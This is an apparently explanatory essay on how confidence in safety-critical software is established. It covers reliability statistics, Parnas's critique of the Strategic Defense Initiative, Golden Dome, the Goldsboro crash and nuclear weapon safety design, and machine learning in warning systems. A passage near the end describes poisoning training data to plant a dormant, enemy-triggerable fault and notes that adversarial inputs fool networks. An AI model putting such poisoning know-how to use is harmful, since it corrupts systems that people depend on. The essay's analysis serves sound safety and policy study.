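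Airlines soon reduce the remaining doubt about an aircraft by flying it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar approach for driverless cars, in which staged deployment limits the risk while safe use builds confidence. A nuclear weapon or a defence against a massed missile attack is almost never called on to work for real, so decades later its users may still depend on the judgment made before it entered service.

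### Results from 2025 and 2026

Small changes in an assessor's assumptions can greatly increase the testing needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants a 99 per cent chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor initially thought every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure would be enough.

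Salako and Muhammad then kept only part of that assumption: the probabilities that the program's failure rate was below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. Within each range, they assumed the worst-case distribution of probability. Under this more conservative assumption, the program needed 46,861 demands without failure. One failure during the test raised the requirement to 52,320 demands, or to 9,229 under the usual assumption. They also point out that an assumption that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another.

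Evidence loses much of its value when a system moves to a new setting. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) analysed a driverless car that had operated safely in winter and would then operate in summer. Their assessor was 80 per cent confident that the car failed in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with these beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure could replace only about 120 such scenarios in summer.

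The exact exchange rate applies only to this numerical example, and the short paper omits the proof. The result also holds only if someone has good reason to believe that the new setting is no worse than the old one. Saudi Arabia was a worse setting than Europe for the Patriot's clock.

Critics can fairly object that the worst case may be one no expert would believe in. But a cautious result shows users how much of their confidence comes from assumptions they never stated. The confidence figures are still judgments, and the mathematics cannot correct for an expert who is 99 per cent confident without good reason.

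### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof treats a program as a mathematical object. The specification states what must be true before the program runs (the precondition) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition). The proof establishes that the postcondition will hold for every input that satisfies the precondition, including inputs that testers would never reach. A computer can check each step of the proof.

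Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, judged that methods for proving programs correct could not yet handle even small software systems. But in 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof for seL4, the central part of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years and was more than 20 times as long as the program. It originally relied on several assumptions the researchers had not proved, including that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler correctly translated the code into machine instructions.

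A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. The radar that reported the Moon as a missile attack worked as specified, so it could have been proved correct. A proof also does not cover anything its mathematical model omits, such as a broken chip.

Writing a proof can nevertheless reveal an assumption that everybody has overlooked. A proof that the Patriot's clock error would never make it lose track of a Scud would have had to assume that the battery had been running for less than about 20 hours. Somebody might then have asked the crews in Saudi Arabia how long they ran their batteries, although the proof would have been valid without that check.

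### Parnas's argument against the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to use sensors and weapons to attack Soviet missiles throughout their flight. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined the panel advising on the program's computers. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight essays on why nobody could trust the software.

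Parnas's argument is about the features of this system. He said he had no objection to defence work in general.

1. The software must recognise and track targets and tell warheads from decoys, but designers cannot know the characteristics of either before the battle. An enemy can change them on the day.
2. An attacker will damage or jam parts of the network, so designers cannot predict which sensors, weapons and communication links will remain.
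3. The computers must meet strict deadlines, but nobody can work out the heaviest load in advance because it depends on the attack.
4. The system will combine many large programs that different groups keep changing.
5. Nobody can test the whole system under realistic conditions before a war.
6. The war will be too short for programmers to find and repair faults.
7. Large programs have become trustworthy only through realistic testing and repair in use.

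Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He meant that the system might work on its first use, but nobody would have good reason to expect it to.

Parnas's seventh premise is the most important because it makes the practical difficulties a reason for distrust. He based it on experience. Even minor changes to aircraft software required ground and flight tests, and faults still appeared in battle. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to repair software, and he had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying computers in Vietnam.

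He also argued from theory that successful tests provide less information about the untested cases between them in software than in equipment that behaves continuously. In such equipment, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so a bridge that safely carries nine tonnes and ten tonnes will carry nine and a half. A program has no such guarantee, because one changed bit can send it down a different path.

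Parnas did not think it would be enough to build the system to tolerate damage. He had seen software survive partial failures only when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack.

### The replies to Parnas

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, reported later in 1985 that suitable software was feasible. The panel agreed with Parnas that the designs then under discussion relied too heavily on a central control program. It recommended a decentralised defence in which groups of weapons would work largely on their own. A fault in one group of weapons would then do limited damage, and engineers could test the groups separately and estimate how the whole defence would perform.

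This reply weakens the second and fourth premises, since a loosely connected system needs less coordination and can keep working after losing some of its parts. Parnas answered that the groups would still have to share data to track missiles and identify decoys. Groups running identical software would also share its design faults. The Eastport estimate holds only if groups that pass their separate tests do not fail together in a real attack.

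Suppose 1,000 warheads must get past three layers of defence, and each layer misses 20 per cent of those that reach it. If the layers fail independently, eight warheads get through on average. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a shared fault disables every layer throughout the attack, the average rises only to 18. That average is a poor guide to the danger, because it combines a 99 per cent chance that about eight warheads get through with a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

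Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories pointed to the American telephone network, a vast, distributed system of computers that worked very reliably. The example shows that size alone does not make software untrustworthy. But it does little to answer the fifth and sixth premises, because telephone engineers could learn from constant use and had time to repair the faults they found.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, also rejected Parnas's pessimism. The physicist Robert Jastrow argued that a defence did not have to be perfect. If it stopped most warheads, Soviet planners could not be sure of destroying American missiles in their silos, so they would have less reason to attack. A defence might deter an attack even if its owners doubted it, because the enemy could not be sure it would fail.

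This is the strongest reply because it changes what the defence has to achieve. A defence that stops 90 per cent of 1,000 warheads lets 100 through, which would be a catastrophe if they were aimed at cities but could leave many missile silos intact if they were aimed at those. A partial defence would not achieve Reagan's original aim, since no country would give up its nuclear weapons for a shield it could not trust. Opponents also feared that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles and decoys.

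The United States ended the programme in 1993 without deploying the system, so events never tested either side's prediction.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national shield in January 2025 by ordering defences against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is to include orbiting interceptors that attack missiles while their engines are still burning. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion, said the system would be ready before the end of his term, and promised a success rate "very close to 100 percent".

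Plans that became public in August 2025 showed one layer in space and three on land, with the first major test of the combined system planned for late 2028. The land layers would use interceptors, radars and possibly lasers. A control system would have to connect new equipment with radars, satellites and interceptors that different contractors built over several decades, as in Parnas's fourth premise.

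The orbital interceptors would have to be highly automated. A long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes, and an interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile. So sensors must detect the launch and computers must choose an interceptor within a minute or two, which leaves a person little time to question the result. A mistake could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew.

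Independent assessments from 2025 were much more cautious than Trump's. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded that reliably defending against even a few fairly simple intercontinental missiles was still very difficult. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that enough orbiting interceptors to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Many are needed because satellites in low orbits keep moving, so only a small share are near the launch site at any moment.

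Computers and simulations have improved enormously since 1985, which helps with the third premise. The first premise still holds, because an enemy can choose new decoys. One full test also cannot show that the success rate is near 100 per cent. After one success, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of failure is 95 per cent, and after ten successes it is 26 per cent. Confidence would have to come mainly from tests of the separate parts and from simulations, whose value depends on how well their designers predicted the attack.

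### The record of existing missile defences

Missile defences have a longer record in tests and in war than they had in 1985. The figures are hard to compare because the targets and the definitions of success differ.

| Defence | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US Ground-based Midcourse Defense, tests from 1999 to 2023 | 12 successes in 21 tests, by the usual count | Planned tests, with prior information about the target; only two targets of intercontinental range |
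| Patriot, 1991 Gulf War | Army claims of over 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel; strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, according to GAO | Iraqi Scuds that often broke apart in flight; poor records |
| Israeli and American defences against Iranian ballistic missiles, June 2025 | About 86%, by Israel's count | Conventional warheads; 12 days of attacks; experience from two Iranian attacks in 2024 |

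The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the American system designed to stop intercontinental missiles, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. It succeeded in 12 of 21 tests, a rate of 57 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 34 to 78 per cent. The interval is calculated as if the tests were repeated trials of one system, although engineers changed the interceptors during the years of testing.

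Crews can improve the odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If four interceptors each have a 57 per cent chance of hitting and fail independently, at least one hits 97 per cent of the time. Against an attack of ten warheads, this takes 40 interceptors and gives a 71 per cent chance of stopping them all. If 10 per cent of each interceptor's failures have a cause that affects all four (a β of 10 per cent), that chance falls to 51 per cent. A convincing decoy is one such cause, because it could draw all four interceptors away from the warhead.

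The Israeli result is the best evidence that a complex missile defence can work in war, and it counts against the claim that such software must fail. It also fits Parnas's seventh premise, since Israeli crews had faced similar missiles twice before and could learn between attacks. A defence against a large nuclear strike would probably have neither advantage. It would also have to meet a much stricter standard, because stopping 86 of 100 nuclear warheads would let 14 through.

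## Designs that stay safe when parts fail

A missile defence has to work against an attack that nobody can rehearse. Preventing a warhead from exploding by accident is easier, because a nuclear explosion requires an exact sequence of events. Designers can make that sequence depend on something that crashes and fires do not produce, so they do not have to predict how each accident will unfold.

The National Security Archive describes an accident in South Dakota in December 1964 that few designers would have predicted. During a check on a Minuteman missile, someone repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse, which fired a small rocket. The warhead fell 75 feet to the floor of the silo. A preliminary examination found no sign that any of the warhead's electrical parts had operated.

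Early American bombs had the simplest protection. Crews kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, factories sealed the core inside the weapon. The Sandia engineer Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that sealed weapons were quicker to use but relied on switches to keep electrical energy away from the detonators. Many of these switches turned when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, and in a crash a short circuit could supply the same voltage.

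### The crash at Goldsboro

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert lost fuel from its right wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight crew members survived. The aircraft carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, and both fell out as it came apart.

Safety pins were meant to keep each bomb's generator from starting. The crew could pull them out with a cord from the cockpit, but during a B-52G crash the twisting fuselage pulled the cord. Bickelman recorded the condition of the parts for Sandia in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961).

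| Part | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/Safe Switch | Safe | Indicator showed "arm", but the contacts had apparently never closed |

When the first bomb hit the ground, a switch in it sent the firing signal. The Arm/Safe Switch, which the crew had left on "safe", stopped that signal from causing an explosion. Bickelman also found a high-voltage safing switch in its safe position but attributed the lack of an explosion to the Arm/Safe Switch.

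Sandia's own assessments differ in tone. Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. In 1969 Parker Jones, another Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a memo about how he had learned to "mistrust the H-Bomb". According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, which left only a low-voltage switch.

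*Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation* (Maggelet, 2013) rejects the claim that the Goldsboro bomb was one step from exploding, noting that two crew members had to apply a specific voltage for a specific time to turn the switch to "arm". That was the intended procedure, but the switch could also turn accidentally. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film that mentions some 30 incidents in which such a switch had operated inadvertently. Weaver adds that crews had flown with bombs whose switches were on because of short circuits or human error.

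The two sides also count safeguards differently. The pins, batteries, timer and parachute all responded to the bomb leaving the aircraft, although they look like many separate barriers. They would respond in the same way whether the bomb fell by accident or was dropped in an attack. In beta-factor terms, nearly all their failures in a break-up had a shared cause. Jones's reading is therefore stronger, although it does not show that an explosion was likely. Calculating the switch's failure rate from the 30 incidents would also require the number of flights on which it stayed safe.

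### One in a billion and one in a million

An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. According to Weaver, it proposed limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Other agencies used other figures, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

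Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in a letter. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates the letter to 14 March 1968. Weaver quotes the limits from a 2005 government glossary. In normal storage and operation, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

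Both limits apply before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, and they cover malfunctions of its components "in the absence of any input except for specified signals". They do not cover a deliberate launch on a false warning or misuse by someone who has the right signals, so they are a poor guide to the risk of accidental war.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) gives the standard as one in a million a year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The two versions match if 10,000 weapons each last ten years and one of them has an accident each year.

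Walske also required every weapon to be one-point safe, meaning that if the explosive around its core is set off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be below one in a million. A weapon starts a nuclear explosion by detonating this explosive at several points at almost the same instant, which squeezes the core evenly. A bullet or a crash would usually set it off at only one point.

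One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro, where the danger was that a proper firing signal would set off the bomb as designed. It also does not stop the explosive from scattering plutonium. After a B-52 and its tanker collided over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the explosive in two bombs detonated on the ground, and American crews removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants.

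### Strong links and weak links

In the late 1960s, engineers in a new safety group at Sandia burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would behave in accidents. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, circuit boards could melt and make new connections, and impacts could force switches closed. The engineers showed the wreckage to managers and Pentagon officials in what they called the "burned board room". Nobody could predict where electricity would flow in a burning weapon, so the engineers looked for a design that would be safe wherever it flowed.

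Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety begins by surrounding the detonators and the parts that fire them with metal barriers that keep out electrical energy from any source. A genuine arming signal still has to get in, so each barrier has a gate called a strong link, a mechanical switch that stays in its safe position when damage disables it. The gate opens only when it receives a long, specific pattern called the unique signal, and it locks permanently if it receives a wrong one. The weapon does not hold the pattern until the crew deliberately arms it.

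If the pattern had 20 steps, each one of two kinds, a random signal would match it about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and the lock would allow only one try. Garwin's launch receiver needed a much longer code because noise had repeated chances to match it. A random signal is only a rough model of a short circuit, which is more likely to produce a steady or regularly repeating voltage, so designers need an irregular pattern.

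No barrier can survive every fire, so designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails before the barriers do. This part may contain a material that melts at a known, fairly low temperature. Once the material has melted, the weapon cannot detonate even if the barriers then fail.

In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong link because it fails at a much lower temperature, but this holds only if the two parts heat up together. Suppose, with invented figures, that weak links fail at 300°C on average with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and strong links at 600°C with a standard deviation of 40. If both follow bell curves and the parts heat up together, the strong link fails first in about one in 100 billion fires. If a jet of flame heats the strong link 300 degrees more than the weak link, the strong link fails first half the time.

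### Supporting a figure that nobody can test

By the rule of three, confirming the accident limit from experience would take three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The United States had more than 30 nuclear weapon accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. Most were not fair trials, because the cores were not in the bombs. Even if all of them had been, they would only have shown that the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident was below about 10 per cent.

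Weaver's alternative is to nest several safety subsystems inside one another. If each independently fails once in 1,000 accidents, two fail together once in a million and three once in a billion. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the figure for one subsystem, so 9,000 tests across three subsystems could replace the three billion needed to test the combined system directly.

As with redundant channels, shared causes can make this multiplication invalid. With a β of 1 per cent, all three subsystems would fail together about once in 100,000 accidents, 10,000 times as often as claimed. Meeting the limit of one in a billion would require that at most one failure in a million have a shared cause, which no test record could establish.

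The safety claim therefore depends on physical reasons why one event is unlikely to defeat every safeguard at once. A single accident would have to either send the right pattern to the strong links or break through the barriers, while leaving the weak links intact. Engineers examine each route with computer models, which they check against tests on parts and whole weapons. Other engineers can look for gaps in this reasoning, which they could not do if they had only a count of failures.

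Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that such risk assessments are subjective and may neglect human error. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for about three decades, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Weaver acknowledges that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe, until accidents and tests exposed the flaws.

The armed services were slow to adopt the new design. In the mid-1970s, a review found that nobody could calculate the chance of a nuclear detonation in some kinds of accident. Senior officials reasoned that gradual improvement was enough because no weapon had ever detonated by accident. In 1990, only half the stockpile had the new protection.

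Some officers had resisted extra safety devices since the 1950s because each was one more part that could turn a warhead into a dud. The objection is correct, but the loss of reliability can be small. If each strong link wrongly blocked one genuine order in 1,000, a force of 400 warheads would lose 0.4 of a warhead on average.

### Locks that need a code

Strong links protect against accidents, but not against a person who has a weapon and knows how to arm it. To stop such a person, engineers developed permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation presents them as part of President Kennedy's response to Goldsboro, but Stevens's history traces them to concern about weapons deployed overseas. Stevens's explanation fits their purpose better, because a code lock guards against a thief or a disobedient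 officer, and neither played a part at Goldsboro.

A physical lock can also remove the need to rely on people to stop in time. For the Pershing II missile, the Army planned computerised exercises in which the countdown would stop one second before take-off. Stevens formally dissented because he thought someone might deliberately launch a missile this way. John Wagner, an Army captain, solved the problem with a safety device in the first stage that needed a coded signal.

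### Systems that have no safe state

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in when something goes wrong, without causing the harm its designers fear. A warhead is in a safe state when it is inert. A warhead that fails this way is a dud, which a force with hundreds of warheads can tolerate.

A warning network has no safe state to fall back on when parts fail, because its silence may hide an attack or, as in November 1961, look like the start of one. A missile defence has no such state either, as the Patriot battery that did not fire at Dhahran showed. Designers can only look for substitutes in how people use the warnings and control the weapons, and each substitute faces the objection that it could weaken deterrence.

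More time to decide would help most with false alarms. If officers need five minutes on average to resolve an alarm, as in the earlier example, extending the time from ten minutes to 30 cuts the unresolved share from 14 per cent to 0.25 per cent. An intercontinental missile's whole flight takes about 30 minutes, so leaders who want longer must be willing to ride out the attack. Opponents answer that an enemy who expects this may hope to destroy the silos and the leaders in one strike. This objection is weaker for a country with many missile submarines at sea.

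Lowering the alert level makes the force more inert. The United States ended its airborne alert the day after the Thule crash of January 1968, and in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the remaining bombers off alert. Removing warheads from missiles would go further. The usual objection is that both sides would rush to put them back in a crisis, and the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. The benefit is also limited. If 80 per cent of the risk of a mistaken launch arises in crises, standing down only in calm times removes at most 20 per cent of it.

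Requiring more people to authorise a launch guards against one person's mistake or malice. American practice already forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and some reformers would require a second official to approve a president's order to strike first. The objection is that requiring two people would weaken deterrence, because an enemy could block retaliation by killing or isolating either one. If each could be reached in 95 per cent of attacks, and the two chances were independent, both could be reached in only about 90 per cent. A rule that covered only first strikes would avoid much of this problem, but its drafters would have to decide whether a launch on warning counts as a first strike.

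Unlike bombers, missiles cannot turn back after launch. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan, killing no one. Test missiles carry equipment that lets controllers destroy them in flight, but American missiles on alert do not. Planners fear that an enemy who stole or forged the destruct command could disable the whole force at once. Separate codes for each missile would reduce that danger, unless a spy stole the complete list. Even if controllers disabled a missile in flight, the other side could detect the launch and respond before the missile fell harmlessly.

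Official reviews of such measures, often called fail-safe reviews, have been rare. A panel under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick carried one out for the Pentagon in the early 1990s. In the defence act for 2022, Congress required a new review of nuclear weapons, their command systems and missile warning, and that year's Nuclear Posture Review committed the Pentagon to it. Much of the work in these reviews is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell which weaknesses the reviewers found or whether anyone corrected them.

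### Leveson's recommendations for nuclear command

Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that are all working, so she looks for dangerous commands as well as broken equipment. Analysts using her method first name the outcome to prevent and diagram who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask when each command would be dangerous, work out how those circumstances could arise, and change the design to prevent them.

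In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used the method shortly before deploying its new missile defence, to look for ways the system might launch an interceptor by mistake. Leveson illustrates the findings with a fictional version. One command, "Fire Enable", prepares a launch station to accept orders to fire, and it is dangerous when there is no threat. The analysts found several ways in which this could happen:

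- Operators could turn off every rule for marking a tracked object as inactive. An old track would then count as a current threat, and one mistaken entry would send the command.
- For a short time after a launch station switched from simulated to live interceptors, the control computer might not know about the change and could send it a test command.
- If an apparent threat turned out to be friendly, the computer would send "Fire Disable" by a different channel. A delayed "Fire Enable" could arrive afterwards and leave the station ready to fire.

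The first two cases can happen without any part breaking. The third matters for any plan to recall or disable weapons, because a cancelled order could still take effect if it arrives after its cancellation. One remedy would be to number the commands and have the weapons ignore any that arrive out of order.

For nuclear command systems, Leveson recommends removing unnecessary complexity, even if that means losing some functions, and using simple hardware instead of software wherever engineers can justify more confidence in the hardware. She wants developers to write detailed requirements before they start programming. She would also treat security as part of safety, so that neither an intruder nor a deceived operator can cause a launch. She would prohibit artificial intelligence in these systems because nobody can yet give adequate grounds for trusting it.

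Leveson's advice on software conflicts with Ding's case for continuous feedback from users, although Ding doubted that his approach suited nuclear command. Her model is the space shuttle's flight software, which NASA developed under close control, with detailed requirements and extensive testing. The software had very few errors in flight, but careful development did not remove the timing fault that delayed the first launch. Leveson rejects claims that the software was free of defects.

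Leveson also accepts that nuclear command can no longer keep software out of critical functions, as she believes it once did. Her method would then have to find the dangerous interactions that simplicity used to prevent. The 2005 analysis shows that the method can find some interactions that a search for broken parts would miss, but it cannot show how many remain. Leveson cites evaluations that favour the method, but she also invented it.

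## Machine learning in weapons that must run for years

Leveson's objection to artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command applies most strongly to machine learning. For decades, armed forces' nuclear operations have used an older kind of AI, in which programmers write if-then rules by hand. Horowitz and colleagues find that these programs can improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples, such as radar tracks labelled "missile" or "aircraft". A computer then adjusts a program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes the rule that the program applies.

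### Correct behaviour that nobody has written down

Testers and mathematicians need a specification, a statement of what a program should do, before they can check it. One sentence is enough to specify a program that converts clock ticks into seconds. "Recognise a missile" is not an adequate specification, because nobody can list every pattern of heat or radar echoes that a missile might produce. Engineers can still prove narrow properties, for instance that a slight change in the brightness of one particular image never changes the program's answer, but such a proof does not show that the answer was right.

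The training examples take the place of a specification, so gaps and mistakes in them become design faults. If none of the examples contains smoke, nobody has decided what the program should do in smoke. Engineers cannot find such a fault by reading the program, the way investigators found the fault in the Patriot's clock. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that methods for interpreting these programs are too immature to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. By contrast, arms inspectors could measure neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical.

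A trained program may still be the better choice. Trained programs have proved far more accurate at recognising objects in images than any rules programmers have written. A buyer may therefore have to choose between a component that makes fewer mistakes and one whose mistakes are easier to find in advance.

### When conditions change

Suppose a program that identifies aircraft misidentifies 0.1 per cent of objects in clear air and 10 per cent in dust, and that 1 per cent of its test took place in dust. Its measured error rate is about 0.2 per cent. If the weapon moves to a place where dust is present 30 per cent of the time, the error rate rises to about 3.1 per cent, although the program has not changed. If an enemy attacks only in dust, the program misidentifies 10 per cent of the attackers.

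Distribution shift is engineers' term for a change in the mix of situations a system faces. Over decades it happens even to a weapon that never moves, because sensors lose sensitivity, airlines buy new aircraft and other countries build missiles that fly differently. The meaning of a signal can change too. A small, slow object over the sea may once have almost certainly been a bird, but may now be a drone. The weapon's owner may not notice the shift, because the weapon rarely has to act.

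An enemy can deliberately change the mix of inputs a weapon receives. Deep neural networks, the many-layered programs behind most recent progress in AI, can give a wrong answer with high confidence when someone alters an input in carefully chosen ways. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that training on altered examples reduced this weakness but that no known method removed it. An enemy who can reach the training data may also poison it so that the program learns the wrong thing. This leaves a dormant fault that the enemy knows how to trigger and the owner does not. Every copy of the program has the same weakness, so identical weapons can repeat the same error.

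Engineers can retrain the program on newer examples, but this weakens the earlier test evidence. When programmers repair a handwritten program, they usually change a few lines and can argue that the rest will behave as before. Retraining may change all the program's internal numbers and make it worse at something it used to do well. Suppose a warning program judges 1,000 unusual objects a year. By the rule of three, three years without a mistake would show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 0.1 per cent. If engineers retrain it every year, each version has at most one year of evidence, which can only show that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent. Conservative Bayesian inference can carry some of the old evidence over to the new version.

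### What a log of failures can leave out

Records from the right conditions can still mislead if they lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* examines this problem for a driverless car's monitor, a program that allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a false alarm) or fail to intervene when it should (a missed detection). Many logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind it was.

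In one of the paper's examples, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind, an overall error rate of 0.008 per cent. If only 100 of those decisions called for the monitor to intervene, an assessor who knew there were four failures, but not of which kind, could not tell whether the monitor had missed none of the dangers or 4 per cent of them. The paper concludes that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously may reach a "dangerously optimistic" result.

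Failures are hard to sort by kind. If a car brakes automatically and no collision follows, the lack of a collision does not show that the braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked, and their answer depends on the simulation. Similarly, after an air-defence gun destroys an object, its crew cannot be sure the object was a threat unless somebody can identify the wreckage.

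The paper deals with missing detail, but its calculations assume a stable operational profile, such as one software version on dry city streets by day within a narrow range of speeds. The old logs of a weapon in service for decades might lack detail and also describe conditions that no longer exist.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and repairing a software bug. If one wrong step ruins the task, a long task resembles a weapon that fails when any one of its parts fails. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of such tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a skilled person would need to do the task.

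Under the exponential failure law, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), so the length at which the chance has fallen to s is −ln(s)/λ. Dividing the length for 80 per cent by the length for 50 per cent cancels λ:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

Ord found that the model fitted early results fairly well, but he presented it as tentative and noted that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts.

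The early results came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, do not fit the rule. The model completed half of tasks that take a person 289 minutes. From this, the rule predicts 80 per cent success on tasks that take a person 93 minutes, but METR found that the model reached that success rate only on tasks of 27 minutes.

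At least two other patterns could produce both figures. The failure rate may fall as a task goes on, because an agent that has made a good start is less likely to go wrong later. A Weibull distribution with a shape parameter k of about 0.48 describes this pattern. Or the tasks may differ in difficulty. An agent that fails on average once every 42 minutes on 40 per cent of tasks and once every 26 hours on the rest would produce nearly the same two figures.

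| Chance of success | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | Two kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 1 minute |

Results at 50 and 80 per cent reliability are weak evidence about very high reliability. As the last row shows, two curves that agree on both measured figures differ about 25-fold at 99 per cent, and a weapon may need to be far more reliable than that.

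METR's estimates are also rough. The 95 per cent interval for the 289-minute estimate ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. At the lower end, the constant rate would imply about 35 minutes at 80 per cent, close to METR's estimate of 27, although that estimate would probably fall as well. Newer models complete much longer tasks, so these figures are useful only for testing the shape of the curve.

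None of these results come from tests of weapons. METR's tasks are mostly software and other computer work, where an agent can often run a test, see an error and try again. No enemy interferes, and a single success rate does not separate false alarms from missed detections. METR also measures task length by how long the work takes a human, whereas a weapon may wait for 20 years, without taking steps at which errors could compound, and then have ten seconds to act.

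The error rate per decision is the useful figure for a program that scans the sky continuously. At ten images a second, the program makes about 315 million decisions a year. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 315 false alarms a year, though many might come from the same cloud in successive images.

### How AI could improve missile warning

A program that makes better use of the sensors' data could reduce both false alarms and missed detections. In the earlier example, the sensor misclassified 2.3 per cent of harmless events and 2.3 per cent of launches with its threshold at 2. If a trained program raised the average score for launches from 4 to 6, a threshold of 3 would cut both error rates to 0.13 per cent.

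The program might do this by combining evidence that officers now have to compare under pressure, such as changes in a flame's brightness, the Sun's position, the view from another satellite and notices of planned launches. It could also save time. If officers resolved an alarm in two and a half minutes on average instead of five, the share still unresolved after ten minutes would fall from 14 per cent to about 2 per cent. Horowitz and colleagues expect well-designed automation to make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide.

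*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises other scholars' concern that machines could escalate a conflict before people can step in. Automation could raise or lower the risk of escalation, because commanders can use the minutes it saves either to launch sooner or to check a warning.

### No attacks to learn from

Warning networks record thousands of harmless events a year, so engineers could measure a trained program's false-alarm rate fairly well. By the rule of three, 3,000 such events without a false alarm would put the rate below 0.1 per cent. The networks have never recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers cannot use the same method to set an upper limit on the share of attacks the program would miss.

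Overall accuracy does not show whether a program can detect rare attacks. If an attack comes on one day in 100,000, a program that always answers "no attack" is right on 99.999 per cent of days. Engineers can give missed attacks more weight in training, but they must then decide how much more and provide examples of attacks for the program to learn from.

Supporters of AI can reply that sensors have detected many real missiles, since countries launch test missiles every year and recent wars have added hundreds of ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. This is a good answer for the narrow task of recognising a rocket, but a much weaker one for recognising a nuclear attack, which could involve the new decoys and jamming that worried Parnas.

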